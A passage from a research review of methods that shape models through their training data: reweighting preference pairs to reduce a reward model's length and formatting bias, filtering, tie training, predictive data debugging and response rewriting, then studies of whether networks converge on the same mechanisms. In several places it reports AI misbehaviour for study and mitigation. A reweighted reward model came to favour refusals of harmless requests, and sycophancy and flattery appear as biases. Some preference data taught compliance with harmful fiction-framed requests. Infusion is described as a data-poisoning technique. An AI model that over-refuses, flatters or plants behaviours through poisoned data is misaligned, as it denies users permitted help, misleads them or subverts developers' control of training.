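The almost nested strings eliminated nesting, whereas the almost equal strings only made it more common. If we assume that every network scores either 0 or 0.91, then roughly 34% of networks learned nesting from the original data and roughly 55% did with the almost equal strings, which slightly more than doubles the odds. With the almost nested strings, none of the 100 networks learned nesting. Even if the true rate were 3%, which would give no nesting networks about 5% of the time in 100 runs, the odds would have fallen by a factor of more than 15.

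Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to rarity, since adding a rare type of string should have a larger effect than adding an already common one. Nesting is also harder to learn. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, networks that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the training task. It may be easier to prevent a network from finding a difficult rule than to make sure it finds one.

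The mixed results also fit poorly with the formula for posterior odds. When the losses are equal, the odds are n raised to the power of the difference in λ, so a difference of just 1 gives odds of 200,000 to one. A split of 34% nesting and 66% counting would require a difference of only about 0.05. The terms that the formula leaves out could matter when the difference is this small, but a simpler explanation is that the initial weights and data order often decide which solution gradient descent reaches. If so, a difference in complexity can predict which way a change in the data will shift the results, but not how many networks will follow each rule.

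Even with the best dataset, a single run had only about an even chance of producing a nesting network. Someone who needs one would have to test each trained network on withheld strings and discard many of the networks. They could instead add a few of those strings to the training data, which would penalise the counting rule directly.

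## Does computed reweighting remove style bias from a large reward model?

The bracket networks were tiny, and researchers could describe both rules the networks might learn. Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a 9-billion-weight reward model whose mechanism nobody has worked out. The model gives higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, and they wanted to reduce this bias by reweighting its training data.

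### Reward models and style bias

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train language models, adjusting a model so that its responses earn higher rewards. A reward model itself learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. If f is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss on the pair is

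ℓ = log(1 + e^(−f))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

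Their benchmark, also called RM-Bench, has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better response has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the same style as the worse response in the three Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

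To see what these splits measure, suppose that a more elaborate style adds a bonus s to the reward, and that the better response leads by c on content. The reward model then ranks the pair correctly if

- c + s > 0 on Easy
- c > 0 on Normal
- c − s > 0 on Hard

A larger bonus raises accuracy on Easy and lowers it on Hard. Without a bonus, accuracy would be the same on all three. Successful debiasing should therefore lower Easy accuracy as well as raise Hard accuracy.

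### From three losses to 74,508 weights

Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a Google language model, as a reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of preference pairs. The trained model scored 87.6% on Easy but only 42.4% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

They then used SGLD to sample 400 settings of the weights near the trained ones, and computed the covariance across these samples between the loss on each training pair and the loss on each of the three RM-Bench splits. These covariances form a response matrix with one row for each split and one column for each of the 74,508 training pairs.

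The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Wang and colleagues used the patterning equation, with a strength α of 250, to convert this target into a weight for each pair. They chose the target and the strength by trying several combinations. The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% were negative.

A negative weight rewards errors without limit, so Wang and colleagues instead swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and used the absolute value of the weight. Swapping pushes f in the same direction as a negative weight, but e^f times as hard. At f = 2, the push is about 7.4 times as strong, while at f = −2, after the network has learned the reversed preference, it is only 0.14 times as strong. Swapping keeps training stable, but training no longer follows the computed weights exactly. The network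 now learned from about 3,900 pairs to prefer the response that the original data rejected.

### Results over five seeds

Wang and colleagues retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs. They also tried a target with 15 losses, one for each combination of subject and difficulty. They did not use RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, to compute the weights. All figures are percent accuracy, averaged over five seeds.

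| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so seed differences can't explain the gain. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 1.4. The network relied less on style but became no better at judging content, about as expected if reweighting mainly reduced the style bonus.

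The results varied widely between subjects. On general chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which closed the gap between them. On code, Hard accuracy went from 29.1% to 29.4%, and Easy accuracy hardly changed either.

Response length may explain this difference. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, the formatted version of a correct chat response is on average more than ten times as long as the concise version, but for code it is only about 1.3 times as long. The original network's bias on code therefore probably comes from something other than length, such as formatting. The reweighting mostly targeted length. Pairs whose chosen response was much longer than the rejected one tended to get less weight, but when the two responses were similar in length, the weights had almost no correlation with lists or headings.

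### A side effect on harmless requests

The worst side effect appeared on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. Here the better response answers the question and the worse one refuses. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, while Hard accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. The retrained network did best when the better response was the less elaborate one, so its style bias had reversed on these prompts.

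Wang and colleagues looked for the cause among the training pairs and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had a negative weight, so training on those rewarded refusing. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless prompts in WildGuard, a safety dataset. Length accounts for about 60% of the reduction in weight, judging by other pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long. The rest seems specific to refusals.

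They then reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained the network with five seeds. The fall in Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before. So fewer than 3% of the training pairs had caused about 70% of the damage. This is good causal evidence, and it shows that reweighting has a practical advantage, because each weight belongs to an example that a person can read. Resetting the same number of other long-versus-short pairs would show how much of the recovery depends on refusals in particular.

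The failure also shows a weakness of coarse targets. Each of the three losses was an average over all subjects, so the equation could meet the target by improving results on chat while worsening them on harmless safety prompts.

The target with 15 losses was meant to prevent such trade-offs. For each subject, it specified a higher loss on Easy, an equally large reduction on Hard, and no change on Normal. With this target, Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points, and overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7. But the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3. Code still hardly improved, even though the target specified the largest change there.

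The score on RewardBench 2 fell probably because the second target required a harsher reweighting, which reversed the labels of 18.1% of the pairs, compared with 5.3% for the first. It also reduced the weight of a group of pairs whose rejected responses were often visibly broken text. These pairs generally helped the network, but they helped more on Easy than on Hard, so they counted against the target in the equation. Giving such pairs a weight of zero rather than reversing them might do less harm, though it would also change the balance of the other effects.

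### Comparison with simpler methods

The weights correlate with length, so a simpler method might be to give less weight to pairs whose chosen response is longer. Wang and colleagues tried this in a single run. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy dropped to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

The length-only rule was much too strong, which makes this comparison less informative. The computed weights have a standard deviation of 0.563 and a correlation of −0.228 with the difference in word count, so they fall by about 0.13 on average for each standard deviation of extra length. The length-only rule lowered weights by 0.563/0.228, or about 2.5, for the same extra length, which is 19 times as steep. A pair whose chosen response was one standard deviation longer than average, relative to the rejected one, got a weight of about −1.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge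 that a different slope might give a better balance, so it is unclear whether a well-tuned length rule would match patterning.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced style bias without retraining the reward model. In *SteerRM*, they used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They looked for features that responded consistently to Markdown in 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, then set the ten strongest to zero whenever the model scored a response.

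Across six reward models based on Llama, this raised Hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points. When the researchers used samples from RM-Bench itself to find the features, the gain on one model was 13.2 points, close to patterning's 14.2. Easy accuracy fell by 6.9 points in that test, about half as much as with the three-loss target. The two methods modified different reward models, so these results don't establish which is better, but patterning has no clear advantage in accuracy.

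SteerRM also shows why a method should not be judged by Hard accuracy alone. Sun and colleagues took features from one reward model and suppressed them in another, Tulu. Tulu's Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but its Easy accuracy fell by 37.7 points and its average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) improved reward models with an even smaller intervention, editing only the final layer, which converts a model's internal signals into a reward. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models, and by 13.0 in the best case. Language models trained with an edited reward model became less wordy and less inclined to flatter the user, while their answers stayed about as good. Wang and colleagues didn't train a language model with their debiased reward model, so we don't know whether patterning has the same benefit.

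The most effective known remedy is more and better data. Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million selected preference pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. One of its models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. This approach reduced the effect of style and, unlike patterning, also improved judgements of content. Patterning is meant for cases where collecting so much data is impractical, and it could also be applied to a larger dataset.

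A reward model can do well on benchmarks and still be biased. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### Using the same weights on other models

Estimating the response matrix took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires another training run. SteerRM, by contrast, doesn't require training the reward model. Patterning would be more practical if the data weights could be computed once and reused, so Wang and colleagues trained three other models with the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the changes in accuracy for the three-loss target, in percentage points.

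| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the other two Gemma models as on the original. This suggests that the weights reflect properties of the training pairs that matter across the Gemma family, and that developers could measure a small model and apply the results to a larger one.

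The gain on Llama has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it may be due to chance. Nobody has computed weights for Llama itself, so it's unclear whether Llama needs different weights or responds less to reweighting under the training settings used. Debiasing can work on Llama reward models, since SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points on another reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Independent tests and the size of the change

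Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, so a network could improve on RM-Bench's prompts and styles without becoming less biased elsewhere. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but they consulted it when choosing targets and strengths, so it isn't a fully independent test. The 15-loss target raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered it on RewardBench 2, so a gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain on the other. A style-controlled benchmark that nobody had used for tuning would give a better estimate of the effect.

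The experiment also doesn't test the theory's numerical predictions. To first order, the losses should change by αβ times the target, where β is the inverse temperature. The sampler used nβ = 300, so β = 300/74,508, or about 0.004, and αβ is about 1. The average loss on Hard should therefore fall by about 2, which is impossible unless it started above 2, because the loss can't go below zero. At this strength, the equation is useful only for predicting the direction of the change.

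A weaker intervention, with target (4, −1, −2) and α = 100 (αβ of about 0.4), gave a better tradeoff. It raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 6.8, with no measurable change on RewardBench 2. Less extreme weights may therefore provide much of the benefit.

Length is also one of the easier biases to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that simple linear edits could reduce biases towards length, expressions of certainty and the position of an answer. Such edits did not readily reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to be harder to specify because it is more entangled with real quality.

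### Behaviour or structure?

The experiment shows control of the network's behaviour but not of its internal structure, because the observables were losses on a benchmark and the tests measured which response the network scored higher. In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet could check the attention heads directly.

Wang and colleagues argue that their observables reflect internal structure because they average each loss over many nearby settings of the weights. This average depends on the shape of the loss landscape around the network, and they think that shape reflects how the network computes rewards. This gives some reason to expect a connection, but they did not examine any internal component of the retrained network to confirm one.

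Several internal changes could produce the same scores. The network might stop detecting length, detect it but no longer use it, or keep the old bonus for length and learn a separate penalty that cancels it. The reversed bias on harmless safety prompts is hard to explain if the network only stopped detecting length. On chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up equal, but both were more than 8 points below Normal accuracy. Style may still have affected individual chat scores in directions that cancelled on average, although comparing a summary with a detailed answer may also just be harder.

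The success of the reweighting doesn't establish that the landscape's shape matters either. If SGLD's pull towards the trained weights, of strength γ, dominates, the draws are little more than random steps around those weights, and the covariance of two losses is approximately

Cov(φ, ℓ) ≈ ∇φ · ∇ℓ / γ

This measures how similar the two gradients are at the trained weights. Pairs whose gradients resemble those of the Hard comparisons would still get more weight, so the method could reduce bias without measuring anything more about the landscape. Retraining with weights computed from gradients alone would show whether the sampling helps.

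The closest follow-up, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), suggests that this concern is realistic. It points out that no one had an independently identified mechanism to check the reward-model measurements against. Ji, Wang and Sun therefore studied Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion weights, on a bracket-matching task, and used interventions to find the circuit responsible. With standard SGLD settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected almost nothing but the pull. It is unknown whether either problem affected the measurements on Gemma.

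Ji and colleagues then restricted the draws to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. At the end of training, the estimated complexity of the model's 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each one. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Measurements based on the loss can therefore be informative about mechanism in a model of this size, but the evidence comes from one model and mostly from one artificial task.

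For the reward model, a more direct test would be to look for features that respond to length and formatting before and after patterning. Sparse autoencoders, which can help find such features, exist for Gemma 2. Sun and colleagues found most of their Markdown features in the first few layers, and suppressing those features reduced the bias, which is causal evidence that they contribute to it. If the length and formatting features were still active after patterning but had less effect on the reward, retraining would have changed how the network uses style rather than whether it detects it.

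## What other methods work back from a wanted model to its training data?

Patterning changes how much each training example counts. Other methods also start from a wanted property, but they remove, add or rewrite examples. Most of them target the network's behavior rather than its internal structure.

### Filtering out unwanted material

The simplest approach is to decide what a network shouldn't learn and remove the text that teaches it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology. Filtering requires only a way to recognise the relevant documents, not any measurements of the network. It suits factual knowledge, because specialised facts mostly appear in documents about their subject.

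The data that produces a mechanism can be spread widely through a training set. For example, repeated pairs of tokens encourage copying, and they occur throughout ordinary text. A developer who removed every passage containing them would also discard a lot of data that teaches other things. Şahin and colleagues' Hapax method avoids this by keeping those passages and ignoring only the loss on the repeated tokens.

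### Adding pairs that differ only in a misleading feature

A trainer who knows which feature misleads a reward model, such as response length, can also add pairs of responses that are equally good and differ only in that feature. Moya and colleagues proposed this method, called tie training, in 2026.

A simple model illustrates why this could work. Let the reward be a weighted sum of two features:

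r = a × quality + b × length

In a tie, the quality terms cancel, so the two rewards differ by bd, where d is the difference in length. If half of the ties favour the longer response and half the shorter one, their average loss is

½ log(1 + e^(−bd)) + ½ log(1 + e^(bd)) ≈ log 2 + (bd)²/8

This is smallest when b = 0. The ties therefore penalize the length weight and do not directly affect the quality weight.

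Adding ties shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose, for example, that when two equally good responses differ in length by one unit, the longer one is preferred in 60% of the original pairs. The best-fitting b is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding an equal number of ties lowers the overall share to 55% and b to 0.20. With nine ties for every original pair, the share is 51% and b is 0.04.

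According to Wang and colleagues, Moya and colleagues prove a more general result for log-linear models. Preference training can pick up a misleading feature because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with features that matter. Tie training reduces the resulting vulnerability without harming what the model learns about those features. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks, which can represent length in many ways and combine it with other features.

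Making the ties may also be difficult, because someone has to identify the misleading feature and find or write responses that differ only in that feature. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties automatically and which features to use them for. Wang and colleagues think susceptibilities contain closely related information.

One of their own results gives this idea some support. Their preference data included OffsetBias, a set of pairs that other researchers had designed by hand to counter style bias. With the 15-loss target, patterning gave these pairs more weight than average, even though the calculation didn't use information about where each pair came from.

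### Forecasting what preference data will teach

Filtering and tie training both require someone to know the problem. *Predictive Data Debugging*, an announcement from the interpretability tools company Goodfire, describes a way to look for problems before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

One method forecasts the effects of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Before training, the method runs the model on the pairs and uses a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each response. It groups features that tend to be active together, then calculates how much more often each group appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones. It predicts that DPO will strengthen the groups that are more common in chosen responses.

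Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to have a noticeable effect.

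The higher figure is good evidence that the forecasts work for common features, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the forecasts work for other prompts. DPO also directly raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, so one would expect features more common in chosen responses to become more common in the model's output. It would be useful to compare the forecasts with those a language model makes after reading a sample of the pairs. Goodfire argues that a language model could only guess what another model will learn, whereas the features measure it directly.

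The method's main advantage may be that it finds behaviours nobody thought to test for. Dolci contained pairs that taught models to comply with harmful requests when framed as fiction, and others that taught them to praise nonsensical ideas about physics. It also had a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish.

### Removing an unwanted lesson

Once they have found an unwanted feature, Bhalla and colleagues can filter the data or change another part of training. Their reasoning starts from a standard result. If training maximises a reward r while penalising changes from the original model, the best new probability of a response y is

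P(y) ∝ P₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ)

where P₀ is the original probability and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two responses are equally likely at first and equally good, but the reward gives one of them an extra 0.2 for using emojis. With τ = 0.1, training makes that response e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward of responses with emojis restores equal odds, and subtracting 0.4 makes the response without emojis 7.4 times as likely.

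This subtraction is called reward shaping. It can remove a reason to use emojis, as filtering can, but it can also create a reason to avoid them. Bhalla and colleagues tried two other methods. Activation steering shifts the model's internal signals towards the unwanted feature during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. Inoculation prompting similarly adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training.

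To test these methods on a known problem, the researchers altered the data for 5% of the prompts so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts. All four methods reduced this considerably. For broader traits, such as overconfidence, filtering individual tokens worked less well than the other methods, probably because these traits aren't confined to a small set of tokens.

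On the original Dolci data, the best method depended on the problem. Token filtering and reward shaping were best at reducing excessive formatting, but targeting one kind, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as emojis and tables. In models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

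Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four of them, but only made-up web links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they stayed above their original level. When they filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage, and suggest that DPO strengthened the existing tendency through related examples. If so, removing the obvious examples from one stage of training isn't enough.

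### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

Patterning depends on reweighting having a predictable effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* for a different behaviour, abstaining from questions that have no reliable answer. They used classical influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by how much each should encourage abstention, then selected examples from both ends of the ranking, usually 2.5% of the data at a time.

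They then retrained four language models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, on several versions of the data. In some versions they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept each question but replaced its response with an abstention or an answer. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the forecast. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they forecast the effects of reweighting poorly.

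A simple calculation suggests why rewriting an example has a stronger effect than deleting or reweighting it. Suppose an example teaches the model to answer a question, and the model already answers with probability 95% and abstains with probability 5%. The example's push towards answering is proportional to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Deleting the example removes this push and doubling its weight doubles it, so either one changes the push by 0.05. Replacing the answer with an abstention removes the push and adds one of 0.95 in the other direction, for a total change of 1, which is 20 times as large.

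The findings are a warning for patterning, but they don't rule it out. Wang and colleagues reweighted all their preference pairs, while Luo and colleagues reweighted only a small fraction of their examples. The two groups also calculated influence differently. Chen, Luo and Pan did get predictable effects from reweighting a small set of examples, but they were changing how quickly induction heads formed during pretraining.

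In the reward-model experiment, Wang and colleagues also did a kind of rewriting when they reversed the preference in pairs with negative weights. There were few such pairs, but by the same reasoning they could have had a large effect. Retraining with these weights set to zero would show how much of the reduction in bias came from the reversals.

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) makes subtler changes to the content of examples, using influence functions to compute small edits that should produce a chosen behaviour. It presents the method as a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled images, editing 100 of 45,000 training images could work about as well as adding a few explicit examples of the behaviour. The edits also affected networks with a different architecture from the one used to compute them.

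This is evidence that one can calculate a change to the training data from a wanted behaviour, at least for image classifiers. The language experiments were preliminary, and the method worked best at strengthening behaviours the model had already learned. Luo and colleagues also report that the effects on transformers and language models diminished with longer training.

### Choosing the most informative physical data

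Susceptibilities can also help researchers choose which conditions to simulate when they generate training data. Hitchcock and colleagues used them to predict that a network would learn about connected paths sooner from sparse grids, and confirmed this by retraining the network.

The prediction depended on which part of the loss the researchers measured. When they included all cells, the susceptibilities mainly reflected that the network fitted grids of medium density best. The advantage of sparse grids appeared only when they isolated the cells that had to be occupied for a path to exist.

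They also checked whether measurements that need less compute would have led to the same choice. The loss didn't rise or fall steadily with density, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the densities. The similarity between each density's gradient and the gradient for the essential cells ranked the densities consistently, although the similarity changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths. Comparing gradients might therefore have been enough in this case, without sampling from the posterior.

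Many kinds of data have no natural setting like density. Hitchcock and colleagues propose creating one from any measurable quantity ψ:

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) e^(hψ(x))

Raising h makes examples with a high ψ more common. The researchers tried this with a small transformer that predicts the motion of 64 particles in a box, using the total force of all collisions as ψ. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads implied that data with more collisions would raise the average loss. The susceptibility changed sign as the network learned to predict collisions. The researchers didn't retrain the network on data with more or fewer collisions, so the result shows that the measurement can track an ability, but not that it can be used to choose better data.

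### How the methods compare

| Method | Target | Change to training | Needs a trained model first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning | Internal structure in small networks, benchmark losses in the reward model | Reweights examples | Yes |
| Hapax | Induction circuit | Ignores the loss on tokens that copying could predict | No |
| Filtering | Knowledge of a topic | Removes documents | No |
| Tie training | Reliance on a known misleading feature | Adds pairs | No |
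| Predictive data debugging | Behaviour, described through internal features | Filters data, or changes the reward, internal signals or prompt | Yes, but not one trained on the preference data |
| Response rewriting | Behaviour | Replaces responses | Yes |
| Infusion | Behaviour | Makes small edits | Yes |
| Susceptibilities for physical data | An ability, such as producing connected paths | Favours some conditions | Yes |

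Wang and Murfet distinguish patterning, which targets averages that describe the network's internals, from influence functions, which usually target predictions, such as the loss on a test example. The distinction is less clear in the reward-model experiment, where the observables were benchmark losses. It is also less clear for predictive data debugging, which uses internal features to describe the data but evaluates the result mostly by the model's responses.

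Methods that don't need a trained model take less work to set up, but researchers have to know which data or feature to target. Predictive data debugging is a compromise. It requires a model whose features researchers can identify, but they can use it to find problems in the preference data before training on it.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on different models and tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. The most informative comparisons come from Luo and colleagues, who reweighted and rewrote the same examples, and Bhalla and colleagues, who tried several interventions on the same preference data. Wang and colleagues' only such comparison for patterning was their test of a length-only rule. They discuss tie training and Infusion as related work but did not test patterning against them.

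A fairer test would apply tie training, response rewriting and patterning to the same reward model and let each change the same number of pairs. It would then measure the results on a benchmark none of them had used. Tie training would have an advantage if the bias were length, because people can easily write pairs that differ in length. Patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias affects the loss, so it should have more of an advantage when nobody can say exactly which feature is responsible.

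## Do networks end up with the same mechanisms whatever the data?

Patterning is only worth the effort if different training data can lead to different mechanisms. One reason to doubt this is that networks often seem to converge on the same mechanisms. The architecture, the optimiser and the broad statistics of the data may make one solution much easier to find than the rest, so that modest changes to the data affect only how soon training finds it. Consistent with this, Elgaar and Amiri's smallest models went through the same phases under four data orders.

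However, convergence can mean several things. Networks might converge on the same behaviour, giving the same outputs even for unusual inputs. They might also converge on the same algorithm, following the same steps from input to output, or on the same implementation, with corresponding heads and neurons carrying out each step. Two networks can behave alike but use different algorithms, or share an algorithm but implement it differently.

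An experiment supports the sceptic only if it changes the data and finds that the mechanism stays the same. Most research on convergence instead keeps the data fixed and changes the seed or the architecture.

### Behaviour

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall found in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) that networks trained on the same dataset tend to learn its examples in a similar order, across many image-classification benchmarks and one text benchmark. The agreement was strongest between networks with the same architecture. Different architectures also learned the same examples first, though the more powerful network sometimes went on to learn additional ones. The researchers also built synthetic datasets on which the pattern disappeared, so the shared order depends partly on the data.

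Networks that agree on ordinary examples can still disagree on unusual ones. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT with different random seeds and found that they had similar test scores but generalised very differently. This is evidence against networks converging on the same behaviour, but it also makes it harder to show that a choice of data shaped a network, because the effect of the data has to be distinguished from the differences between seeds.

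Some of those differences are accidents of the test set, whose examples may happen to suit one network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates these accidents from real differences. When researchers fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task, its error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. They estimated that this would fall to 0.21 points on an unlimited test set, so real differences made up about 7% of the variance (0.21²/0.80²). For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and real differences made up about 86%. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation between seeds for each model.

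### Representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that encodes it at some layer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that representations are becoming more alike across models, even between vision and language models as both get larger. They suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

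*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations. This excess grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so they look more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model and measured how much similarity remained.

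After this correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, but models still agreed about which inputs are close together. Let N_X(i) and N_Y(i) be the k inputs nearest to input i in two models' representations. The agreement score is

average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The chance level for this score is k/(n − 1), regardless of model size. For k = 10 and n = 1,001, that is 1%.

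You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that some global structure converges too. In each representation, they connected all the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models shared. Larger models generally shared more links. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend with size flattened. This may be because training leaves some freedom to stretch a representation. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), if a model makes predictions through a linear output layer, its representation is determined only up to an invertible linear transformation, which can change distances.

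Large models therefore seem to represent the same inputs as related, but they could still process them with different algorithms. These studies also compared existing models, and nobody had tried to make those models differ by changing their training data.

### Clock and pizza

Modular addition, the task LeDoux used to study data order, is a better test of convergence on an algorithm because researchers can write the candidates down. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, much as one adds three hours to ten o'clock. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice of the circle contains it. For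 a candidate answer c, their scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the average's distance from the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre, the factor is zero, and every answer gets the same score. For 1 and 2, the factor is about 0.97. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

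Zhong and colleagues kept the training set the same and found that the architecture largely determined which algorithm formed. They blended ordinary attention with constant attention, which treats all positions alike. Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm when most of the attention was constant, and the clock algorithm when most of it was ordinary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch to the clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles.

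These results are evidence against the view that networks always learn the same algorithm, but they don't support the claim that training data can control which one they learn. If changing the architecture changes the algorithm while the data stay fixed, the sceptic is partly right to doubt the influence of data.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows down the answer approximately, and the number of frequencies needed grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues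 accept that the underlying circuits may differ, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the circuits are nearly the same too. They model each first-layer neuron as computing

cos(2πka/59 + φ) + cos(2πkb/59 + ψ)
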